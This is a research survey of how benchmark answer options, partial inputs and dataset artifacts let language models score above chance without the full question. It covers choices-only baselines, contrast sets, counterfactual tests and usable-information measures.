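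Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, used software to find Wikipedia passages related to a set of options, counted how many passages were closest in meaning to each option, and picked the option with the most. Without using the question, this rule scored up to 9.0% above guessing on three sets of factual questions. Correct answers tend to be things people write about more. A language model trained on similar text could well favor options that appear in it more often.

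The third explanation is that the model infers the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer its own question. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as choosing an answer directly. Replacing the invented question with a random one from the test lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions helped.

The researchers then read 50 cases in which LLaMA-2 answered an ARC question correctly this way and 50 in which it did not. In 43 of the successful cases, one of the options answered the question LLaMA-2 had invented, and 42% of those 43 invented questions had the same meaning as the original. None of the invented questions in the unsuccessful cases had the same meaning as the original. One original question describes logging companies that do not replant trees and asks how this might affect people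 who need boards. LLaMA-2 generated a question about what will happen if demand for lumber is high and the supply of trees is low, and the researchers counted it as a match.

They also had a person answer the questions LLaMA-2 had invented in another sample of 100 ARC items.

| Invented question | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original | 28 | 100% |
| Different, but one or more options answer it | 57 | 29.3% |
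| No option answers it | 15 | 0% |

These figures give an overall score of about 45%. On the 72 items where LLaMA-2 did not recover the question, the average is 23%, or 28% with lucky guesses added for the last row. So in this sample, nearly all of the advantage over guessing comes from recovered questions. The researchers are more cautious, noting that the two-step method and the direct choices-only prompt agreed only moderately on which items they got right (0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). The models may therefore have used other strategies when they chose directly.

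### Fine-tuning on the options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's training set if there was one, and otherwise on a random half of the test questions, keeping the other half for testing. The last column of the table again gives the share solved after allowing for lucky guesses.

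| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only score | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, and SuperGPQA tests graduate-level knowledge in 285 fields. MMMU-Pro contains questions about images, and Qwen3-4B received neither the image nor the question.

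The MMMU-Pro score may be too high. Each question in that benchmark has two versions, one as text and one as a screenshot, and Chandak and colleagues pooled the two. Unless they kept both versions of a question in the same half of the data, the model was trained on the options and answers of many test items.

When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning it, the model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, 18 points less than after fine-tuning. A prompted model can use only general patterns in correct answers, while a fine-tuned model has also learned the patterns specific to MMLU-Pro.

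The researchers give examples of such cues from questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly. One question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine of the ten options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the correct one is "0" with no unit. Another asks which parts of eukaryotic cells bacteria lack. The correct option lists six cell parts, while the others list three each. These examples show that the cues exist, but the model may have used different ones.

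Prompting Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning detects a modest part of what MMLU-Pro's answer choices reveal about the correct answers, but misses most of it. Fine-tuning does not always give the higher score, however, since the prompted models did better than the trained T5 on ARC. Designers therefore need both tests, and even the higher score is only a lower bound on how well a model can do from the choices alone.

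### When language models write the wrong options

MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, which raises the number of options from four to ten. This lowers chance from 25% to 10%, yet the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro and 39% on MMLU. A classifier would score the same on both if it recognised all six added options as wrong and did as well on the remaining four as on MMLU. The two benchmarks do not contain exactly the same questions, so the close match may be partly a coincidence, but the added options seem to have made the answer almost no harder for a trained classifier to guess.

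Chandak and colleagues give further examples of the same problem. SuperGPQA's makers used language models to expand on GPQA, a smaller benchmark built with explicit measures against choices-only shortcuts. YourBench is a tool that uses a language model to write questions and all their options from a document. The fine-tuned model scored 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU and 39% on MMLU itself. It scored 87% on HellaSwag, which has machine-written wrong endings, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag.

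These are not controlled comparisons, because the benchmarks also differ in their questions and in how their makers filtered them. The YourBench result is still relevant to the advice of Balepur and colleagues, who had told dataset makers to produce correct and wrong answers in the same way so that style would not give the answer away. In YourBench, one language model writes both, yet the options give the answer away more than MMLU's do. Perhaps a model includes details when it writes a correct answer from a document but leaves them out when it invents wrong ones.

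However, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that for nearly all models that do not reason before answering, MMLU-Pro's options are harder to exploit than MMLU's. These models had not trained on MMLU-Pro's options, so they could not have learned what GPT-4 Turbo's additions look like. Zotos and colleagues found that wrong options written by language models are often about as common in text corpora as those written by experts. Machine-written options thus seem to be a problem mainly when a model can learn their style from examples.

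### An exam for judges

Options written by people can also give away the answer. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested language models on 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight random orders per question, and averaged 38.3% accuracy. It chose correctly all eight times on 1,419 questions, compared with fewer than one expected from guessing.

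Testing the options in several orders matters because a model can score above chance by favoring one letter. Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" to 92% of the items and scored 29.2%, because A is the correct letter more often than B, C or D. To correct for this, Ovcharov put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model chooses letters without regard to content, its accuracies in the four positions add up to 100%, so their average is 25%. An average above 25% must therefore come from the content of the options.

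Ovcharov applied this correction to 18 other models on the 8,128 questions that Haiku could not reliably answer from the options.

| Model | Points above chance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Each of the other 14 | at most 3.1 |

GPT-5.6 therefore picks the right option more than half the time on questions that had looked nearly safe with a weaker model.

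One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform minor everyday transactions, and one wrong option is to perform *various* everyday transactions. Ukraine's civil code uses the first phrase, and the second is not legal language. A model that has learned the code's wording can tell them apart without the question. Copying from the law does not explain the scores, however, because a program that searched 280,059 legal texts for the options answered only 12.8% correctly. Ovcharov also looked for signs that the models had memorised the published exam and found none.

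Models scored at chance on the same test with LEXam, a benchmark of law exams. Its four-option items have answers like "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question, so without the question these options have no content for a model to recognise.

### What models write when they reason about the options

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) studied how newer models choose answers. They tested 12 models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question. In both conditions, the models were tested answering directly and writing out their reasoning first. All of them beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

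Reasoning significantly raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When the models also saw the question, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 combinations (the paper's introduction gives 27). The table shows choices-only scores for five of the models.

| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
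| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |

GPT-5 Mini gains more than six points on both benchmarks, while the other models gain little or nothing. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raises its score only slightly.

The wording of the prompt can affect scores as much as reasoning does. The researchers told the models to use "any strategy necessary". With a more standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on ARC with reasoning fell from 48.4% to 41.3%, mostly because models declined to answer more often.

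On SuperGPQA, some models that answered without reasoning first, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about the same with and without the question. As with the Cambridge C1 passages, the gap was small because the models scored poorly with the full input. When the same models reasoned before answering, they scored clearly higher with the question than without it.

To find out what strategies the models used on ARC, one of the researchers sorted 180 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer). The traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B and included successes and failures. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of them and agreed with the first 93% of the time.

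| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact that supports an option | That living things need energy to survive is universally true |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Finding a pattern across the options | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | It must be about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

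Balepur, Desai and Rudinger regard only the last strategy as a clear problem. The other four use skills that the test is meant to measure, or more advanced ones, as students do when they make an informed guess. On ARC, traces with shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure.

The researchers also compared the questions that the model inferred in its traces with the original questions. On ARC, the two matched in 83% of cases when the model chose the correct option and in 9% when it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

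### Leak or inference?

These results support two interpretations of a high choices-only score. Chandak and colleagues attribute it to differences between correct and wrong options that a classifier can learn, so they do not take it as evidence that a model can answer questions. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that a model may instead infer the question from the choices, which takes knowledge and skill. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for finding flawed questions, uses this distinction and reports a shortcut only if the inferred question differs from the real one.

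The best explanation for these scores depends partly on the benchmark and the method. Chandak and colleagues got a similar score on MMLU by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a relative of BERT with about 500 million parameters. A model of that size is unlikely to be reconstructing college-level exam questions, so a leak is the better explanation. On ARC, training T5 revealed no exploitable patterns, while much larger models did well by prompting alone, which suggests knowledge or inference.

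For an individual item, inferring the question can be hard to distinguish from picking the odd one out. One ARC item has the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum. In its trace, the model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal. It then chose trees because "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" seemed the more likely school question. This choice could be described either way. A question with a single correct answer needs an option that differs from the others in some relevant way, so such clues are difficult to avoid.

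The contrast between 83% and 9% is also weaker evidence for inference than it looks. An invented question with the same meaning as the original has the same correct answer, so a model that inferred the original question would choose a wrong option only if it then answered that question incorrectly. A low match rate among failures is therefore nearly guaranteed.

The 83% match rate is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the model inferred the question before choosing an answer. A model might choose "trees" because it stands out, then think of a question to justify the choice. To check this, one could give a model the options with the correct one marked and ask it to write the question. If about 83% of those questions also matched the original, the match rate would be no evidence that the model had inferred the question first. The researchers found that, on ARC, traces containing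 an inferred question were no more likely to succeed than traces without one.

A model may also remember the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 language models only the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write the missing questions. A judge model rated 26.8% of Qwen 3.7 Plus's reconstructions as successful, 25.9% of GPT-5.6 Luna's, and 9.3% of the weakest model's. When the models were later given the questions, they correctly answered 88.4% of those they had successfully reconstructed and 81.0% of the others. This difference could arise because the models had seen some of the questions in training, or because some questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer. The successful reconstructions contained on average only 18.5% of the original's words (with rare words counting for more), so the models were not reciting the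 text. They could still have remembered roughly what the questions were about, and Nananukul and Kejriwal say that their test cannot separate memory from inference.

Reasoning traces could settle the matter if they reliably described how a model reached its answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger ran three checks on this:

1. They compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. The models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict.
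2. They gave the traces to GPT-5, which could tell which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time.
3. They altered the options in 42 items, for example by duplicating the correct answer or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

A model could pass the first two checks even if it chose an answer first and generated its reasons afterwards. The third check shows that conspicuous changes appear in the traces, but a slight difference in length or style might influence a choice without appearing there. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence". Traces can help identify possible cues, but they cannot establish what share of the successes came from inference.

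Changing the options is a better test. In one of the researchers' examples, an ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, and its trace described the engine as the only option that does not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct but does belong in a kitchen, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

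If Gemini had inferred that the question was about giving off heat, the gas stove would have been just as good an answer as the engine. Its switch to the bottle therefore supports the first trace's reasoning about the kitchen. This is only one item, and any change to the options can affect a model's choice in other ways. Repeating this kind of replacement on several hundred items could help estimate how often models rely on an odd one out and how often they infer the question.

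## What a high or a low score proves about a benchmark

A high partial-input score is good evidence that systems can solve some items without the hidden part. Researchers have also concluded from such scores that the benchmark as a whole is easy and that full-input models ignore the hidden part, but the scores are not good evidence for either conclusion.

If a question-only baseline scores 60% on a four-option test, it can evidently solve about 47% of the questions without the passage, not counting lucky guesses. This holds whether the baseline relied on artifacts, general knowledge or contamination.

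Whether the benchmark is easy depends on the questions the baseline gets wrong. Suppose the baseline scores 60% without the passage and people score 95%. If the best full-input model scores 65%, the test is still hard for machines, even though many of its questions can be answered without the passage. If the best model scores 94%, the test is nearly solved. The baseline score is the same in both cases, and shows only that a full-input score must be above 60% before it is evidence that a model uses the passage.

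Showing that full-input models ignore the passage requires evidence about those models. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that a partial-input baseline is a different model, so its score is evidence of what the data contain, not of what a full-input model does with them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating. The learner has to cheat if given only part of each example, but may still learn to do the task properly if given the complete examples.

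### How many correct answers the two models share

The two scores limit how many questions both models can have answered correctly. Suppose the full-input model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the partial-input baseline gets 60 right. The overlap is smallest, at 40 questions, if the baseline correctly answers all 20 questions that the full-input model gets wrong. It is largest, at 60 questions, if the full-input model correctly answers every question that the baseline does. The baseline therefore solves between half and three quarters of the questions that the full-input model solves.

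In general, if F is the full-input score and P the partial-input score, both as fractions, then

max(0, F + P − 1) ≤ share that both get right ≤ min(F, P).

Dividing the bounds by F expresses them as a share of the full-input model's correct answers. The table applies them to the models that Liusie, Raina and Gales trained with and without passages.

| Benchmark | Full input | Without passage | Share of full-input successes also solved without passage |
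|---|---|---|---|
| COSMOSQA | 84.5% | 68.5% | 63–81% |
| RACE++ | 85.0% | 57.3% | 50–67% |
| ReClor | 69.8% | 51.8% | 31–74% |

The range is widest for ReClor because both models make many mistakes, which could fall on the same questions or on different ones. Anyone with both models' answers to each question can count the overlap instead of bounding it.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compares two models on a benchmark of failed runs by AI agents, where the task is to find the step at which a run went wrong. GPT-4.1 read all the steps so far, while a simple word-based classifier read only the current step. Each was right on 82 of 163 runs. With those scores, both could have been right on the same run anywhere from 1 to 82 times. The actual number was 36, slightly fewer than the 41 expected if their successes were unrelated. The classifier did better on errors that researchers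 had planted (65.7% against 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 did better on failures that had occurred naturally (54.5% against 20.0%). The equal scores therefore do not show that GPT-4.1 was doing nothing more than the classifier.

The difference between two scores hides the same information. As Xu and Gao note, it equals the number of items one model gains minus the number it loses. If a model scores 80% with the passage and 60% without it, the passage could have helped on 20% of the questions and hurt on none, or helped on 40% and hurt on 20%.

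Even if the full-input model and the question-only baseline answered exactly the same questions correctly, that would not show that the full-input model doesn't use the passage. It may use the passage to find answers that the baseline predicts from the question alone.

### A trivial dataset that the baselines fail

A low partial-input score is even easier to misread than a high one. Feng and colleagues showed this by building datasets that are trivial to solve with the full input but impossible with part of it. They started from SNLI, a crowdsourced dataset of premises and hypotheses. In one version, they copied each item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the label. A hypothesis-only model receives three identical items with different labels and can do no better than chance, while a full-input model only has to copy the premise. A premise-only baseline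 would reveal that the premises contain the labels.

Another version hides the label from both baselines. It has one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and one in the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the label depends on the combination.

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
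| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. A model that sees only "A" therefore has three equally likely labels to choose from, and so does a model that sees only "B". A model that sees both can look up the answer. In the most extreme form of the dataset, the nine combinations are the only items. Both baselines then score 33%, and a full-input model scores 100% without understanding a word of English. (If the original sentences stay in place, a hypothesis-only model can still use familiar clues such as "nobody", so it scores above chance, but it cannot use the code.)

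A reading comprehension model can answer some questions by matching words, for example by picking the name in the passage that appears next to words from the question. This rule needs both the question and the passage, so neither a question-only nor a passage-only baseline can detect it. The eight-feature classifier did well on the CNN dataset with cues of this kind.

### One noun from the premise

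Feng and colleagues then looked for a cue of this kind in the real SNLI. They trained a BERT-based classifier on three versions of the data.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 70.1% |
| Hypothesis and the last noun of the premise | 74.6% |
| Hypothesis and full premise | 88.3% |

Researchers often call the items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong "hard". Here, they make up 29.9% of the test set. Adding the extra noun raises accuracy by 4.5 points, so Feng and colleagues report that the model with the noun solves 15% of the hard items. This appears to be a net figure. If that model also gets some items wrong that the hypothesis-only model solved, it must solve more than 15% of the hard ones.

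In one item, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model predicts entailment, but the model also given the word "camera" correctly predicts contradiction, apparently because people in the training data who look at a camera are usually smiling.

Feng and colleagues count the noun as an artifact because they consider it useless to a person. That is convincing for "camera" but less so for their example with the noun "train" and the hypothesis "A boy is playing with toys." Someone who knows that the premise mentions a train has a sensible reason to think of toys, so some of the 4.5 points may come from ordinary evidence about the premise. Either way, a model needs very little of the premise to solve many of the items that had looked hard, and a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect this.

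### The verdict on SQuAD

Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD is carefully designed and challenging, which Feng and colleagues cite as an example of inferring too much from failed baselines. QANet's low scores without the question or the passage are evidence that SQuAD can't easily be answered from either one alone. They don't show whether SQuAD contains cues that link the question to the passage, and later tests with single sentences and coded words found many such cues.

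Calling SQuAD "challenging" may still be right in a narrower sense. If the question alone and the passage alone both reveal little about the answer, SQuAD avoids faults that spoiled parts of bAbI and the Children's Book Test. But "challenging" means that it is hard to work out the answer from both texts together, and an experiment that withholds one of them can't measure that.

### Usable information

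The code words also show that a percentage is an awkward way to express what each part of the input contributes. A theory of information that accounts for the reader's abilities can express it more exactly. In ordinary information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead define information relative to a family of models, V, such as all networks with BERT's architecture, whatever their weights. For such a network, the encrypted message contains almost no usable information.

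For a reading test, let Q be the question, P the passage and A the answer. A model f that sees a question q gives the answer a a probability f[q](a). The uncertainty that remains about the answer is

H_V(A | Q) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[Q](A)].

E stands for the average over all items, and "inf" for the lowest value that models in the family can approach. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 1 has an uncertainty of 0 bits, and one that always gives it a probability of 1/4 has an uncertainty of 2 bits. Without any input, the uncertainty is H_V(A). The usable information in the question is the reduction it brings about:

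I_V(Q → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | Q).

Xu and colleagues require that the family include models that ignore their input, which guarantees that this quantity is never negative.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to several inputs. Their formula gives what the passage adds for a reader who already has the question:

I_V(P → A | Q) = H_V(A | Q) − H_V(A | Q, P).

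The information that the passage adds is the difference between the uncertainty of the best question-only model and that of the best full-input model. Liusie and colleagues' contextual mutual information estimates this difference using two trained models.

Hewitt and colleagues give the second model both inputs, so that the added part has to supply only what is missing. Measuring how much the passage and the question each reveal alone, then subtracting, can miss this information. In the code word example, each word alone provides 0 bits, so the subtraction gives 0. But someone who already has one word learns the label completely from the other, which is worth log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

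### SNLI in bits

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, proposed measuring a dataset's difficulty for a family of models by how little usable information those models can extract from the input. They trained BERT on several altered versions of SNLI and measured how many bits of usable information each version provides. The last column is the unweighted average of the three classes, which are almost equally common.

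| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| Both, with words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Words that both contain | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The SNLI premise alone gives BERT no usable information, but adding it to the hypothesis raises the usable information from 0.57 to 1.19 bits. That 0.62-bit increase, more than half of the total, is available only when BERT sees both sentences.

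Accuracy makes the hypothesis look more informative than the measurement in bits does. Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only model closes 66% of the gap between the most common label (34.3%) and the full-input model, whereas in bits the hypothesis provides only 48% of the total. The two studies used different classifiers, but a difference like this can also arise because accuracy doesn't measure confidence. A prediction counts as correct even if the model gives the right label a probability of only 55%. If the premise raises that probability to 99%, the number of bits goes up but the accuracy stays the same.

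A large contribution from the hidden part doesn't show that a dataset requires understanding. In the code-word dataset, the premise contributes the maximum possible. In SNLI, shuffling the words preserves 94% of the usable information, so most of what BERT gains from seeing both sentences doesn't depend on word order.

The framework can detect such a cue only if someone thinks of testing for it. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses usable information to define ten standard tests for datasets, including whether one part of the input is sufficient for predicting the label and whether it is necessary. The code-word dataset would pass the obvious tests, since neither part is sufficient and both are necessary. But the tests can also be applied to features that relate the two parts. Zhang and colleagues hid every word in SNLI except those that occur in both the premise and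 the hypothesis, and a T5 model could still extract 0.289 of the 0.969 bits available from the full text. They had set a tolerance of 0.01 bits, so SNLI failed the test.

### Why one classifier gives only a lower bound

The definition of usable information refers to the best model in a family, but researchers can only train particular ones. A trained question-only model is at best as good as the best possible one, so its average uncertainty is at least H_V(A | Q). Subtracting it from H_V(A) therefore gives at most the true usable information. For example, if four answers are equally likely, H_V(A) is 2 bits. A question-only model with an uncertainty of 1.5 bits proves that the question reveals at least 0.5 bits. Another model might get the uncertainty down to 1.2 bits and reveal 0.8. (A small test set can distort the estimate in either direction.)

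A larger family of models can only lower the uncertainty, because it contains every model in the smaller family. But a model from the larger family may not do better after training, because it may have too few examples or overfit. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that after ten passes through the training data, their estimates of how many bits of information SNLI inputs give about the labels had dropped to their lowest point, while accuracy had hardly fallen. The models had become less sure of the right labels well before they began to choose wrong ones. A researcher who measured only bits at that stage would have underestimated what the input reveals.

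The passage's contribution is the difference between the uncertainty without it and the uncertainty with it. Training can leave both uncertainties too high, so the estimated contribution can be too high or too low. Suppose the best models would reach 1.2 bits without the passage and 0.4 with it, a contribution of 0.8 bits. If a weak question-only model reached only 1.5 bits, the estimate would rise to 1.1, making the passage look more necessary than it is. If the question-only model were the best possible but a weak full-input model reached only 0.9 bits, the estimate would fall to 0.3, making the passage look less necessary than it is. A weak full-input model led to this kind of underestimate with the Cambridge C1 questions.

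### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

To find out whether full-input models rely on a shortcut, researchers have to change the input so that the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Srikanth and Rudinger did this for SNLI and for a related dataset, δ-SNLI, in which a system decides whether an additional sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and 91% with the full input. On δ-SNLI, it scored 65% with the additional sentence alone and 82% with the full input.

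They chose 600 items, half from each dataset, that a partial-input RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They then rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed. One SNLI hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise, in which the girl walks an ox through a green field, contradicts the hypothesis. The new premise, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara, entails it. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and score close to zero on these items.

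| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The full-input RoBERTa averaged 73% on the edited SNLI items and 75–76% on those from δ-SNLI. It had trained only on the ordinary datasets, artifacts included, yet it usually gave the label that fit the new premise. A word-counting model that also saw both sentences scored only 16% on the edited SNLI items.

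Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on neutral items they changed into entailments. With 50 items in each cell, chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Perhaps hypotheses written to be neutral contain clues strong enough to override the premise, or the rewritten premises support them less plainly. The overall drop from 91% to 73% has the same two possible causes. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which raise the suspicion that a model ignores its context but don't prove it.

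### Swapping in an unrelated passage

Rewriting items by hand limits the size of a test. Elazar and colleagues automated the rewriting with their counterfactual attentiveness test, which replaces the premise or passage with one from a randomly chosen item. After the swap, the correct label is almost always "neutral" or "no answer". The test uses only items for which the model originally gave some other answer, and measures how often the model then changes its answer.

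Twelve fine-tuned models changed their answers 98–99% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, but only 47–82% of the time on MNLI. Some models trained on MNLI therefore often gave a hypothesis the same label whatever the premise was. This result is more mixed than Srikanth and Rudinger's, and suggests that how much a model relies on a shortcut depends heavily on the dataset.

The score on SQuAD 2.0 is weaker evidence of reading than it seems. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score almost perfectly just by matching words, because a random passage shares few words with the question. A high score shows that the model uses the passage, but the model may only be checking whether the passage is on the right subject.

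Low scores are also ambiguous. Premises and hypotheses in MNLI are normally about the same thing, so a fine-tuned model has rarely seen an unrelated pair. It might compare the two sentences, find nothing in common and label the pair a contradiction. If it had also labeled the original pair a contradiction, the test would count it as inattentive even though it had used the premise. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs to the training data of T5-large, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7% while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned to use the premise more, or only to label unrelated pairs as neutral.

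Elazar and colleagues also compared attentiveness with partial-input scores and report that models are attentive on some datasets where those scores are high. Their main example is SQuAD 2.0, with a question-only score of 98.5%. The models apparently received random passages, for which "no answer" would nearly always be correct. The score can hardly be the share of questions that the model answered, because BERT scored only 81.9 F1 with the real passages in Sugawara and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is more reliable for MNLI, where a hypothesis-only model scored 61.7% and always choosing the most common label would score 35.4%.

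GPT-3's attentiveness on MNLI fell from 92.9% with no solved examples in the prompt to 62.0% with nine, although its accuracy rose. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the dataset. But memorisation alone would not explain why its attentiveness was so high without examples, unless the examples helped it recognise the dataset.

### A contrast set for language models

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested whether shortcuts in the options explain models' rankings on multiple-choice leaderboards. They used a contrast set, which consists of pairs of items in which a small change to the input changes the correct answer. In one pair, both items offer "the sun" and "the rain" as options, but the correct answer is "the sun" for one question and "the rain" for the other. A system that chooses by the options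 alone will pick the same option both times and get exactly one right, so it scores 50%.

They found the pairs automatically in 7,611 questions from six datasets, mostly on common sense and elementary science:

1. They linked two questions if the correct answer to each meant the same as a wrong option of the other.
2. They selected the largest possible set of links in which no question appears twice.
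3. For each linked pair, they kept the two questions and offered the two correct answers as the only options.

The resulting set has 820 questions. Both options are usually plausible because each answer had already served as a wrong option for the other question.

Balepur and Rudinger ran 12 language models on the original questions and on the contrast set. The models often beat chance on the original questions when given only the options, and those with higher full-input scores tended to have higher choices-only scores. But when the models saw the questions too, the two tests ranked them almost identically. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. This means the two tests disagreed on the order of about four of the 66 pairs of models with five examples, and about three with ten.

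This is good evidence that no model had risen far above the others by exploiting the options, but shortcuts could still have inflated the scores themselves. If every model gained ten points from the options on the original test and none on the contrast set, the ranking would stay the same. Balepur and Rudinger limit their main claim to rankings, and they also warn against subtracting a choices-only score from a full-input score to remove the effect of shortcuts. The overlap bounds show why, since a model that can answer a question from the options alone may still answer it by reading the question when the question is provided.

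The 12 models also date from before reasoning models became common. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options, and finds that reasoning models are especially good at exploiting the options. Working backwards from the options usually requires the question, so it is a different kind of shortcut, which a contrast set would not penalise.

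### Scoring what the question changes

In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) tried to separate the influence of the question from that of the options within a single model. They had the model score each option twice, once with the question and once with an empty string in its place. They attributed the second score to the options, and the difference between the two scores to the question. They called a decision choice-sensitive if the options contributed more than the question to the gap between the model's two highest-scoring options.

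On HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and MMLU, about 20–40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed the options, and about 50–60% were when the model only scored how likely each option was as a continuation of the question. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were generally less sensitive.

A decision can be choice-sensitive by the definition even when the question alone would have led to the same answer. This happens, for example, if the options give A a 1.1-point lead over B and the question gives A a 1.0-point lead. These figures therefore do not mean that the question was irrelevant to 20–60% of the answers.

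As a remedy, Cho and colleagues propose a score called the normalized probability shift by the question (NPSQ). For an option x, a question Q and a set of options C, it is

NPSQ = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)].

The numerator is how much the question raises the option's probability, and the denominator is the most it could rise, from its initial value to 1. The score is therefore 1 if the question makes the model certain of the option, 0 if the probability doesn't change, and negative if it falls. The model's answer is the option with the highest score.

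| Option | Probability without question | Probability with question | NPSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

With these invented numbers, ordinary scoring picks A, which is still twice as probable as B. NPSQ picks B because the question raised B's probability more than A's.

Cho and colleagues tested the NPSQ score by replacing a wrong option with an irrelevant phrase. In one item, about a man taking a loaf of bread out of the oven, the replacement is "Hello, everyone." A language model may find this phrase likely just because it is short and common. Such replacements greatly reduced accuracy under ordinary scoring, but accuracy under NPSQ remained stable.

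NPSQ helps identify which option the question supports, but it can discard good evidence. If the model has sound reasons to consider A likely before it sees the question, A is still the better answer in the table. A model could also score well by matching words between the question and an option, because NPSQ doesn't distinguish this from understanding the question.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models

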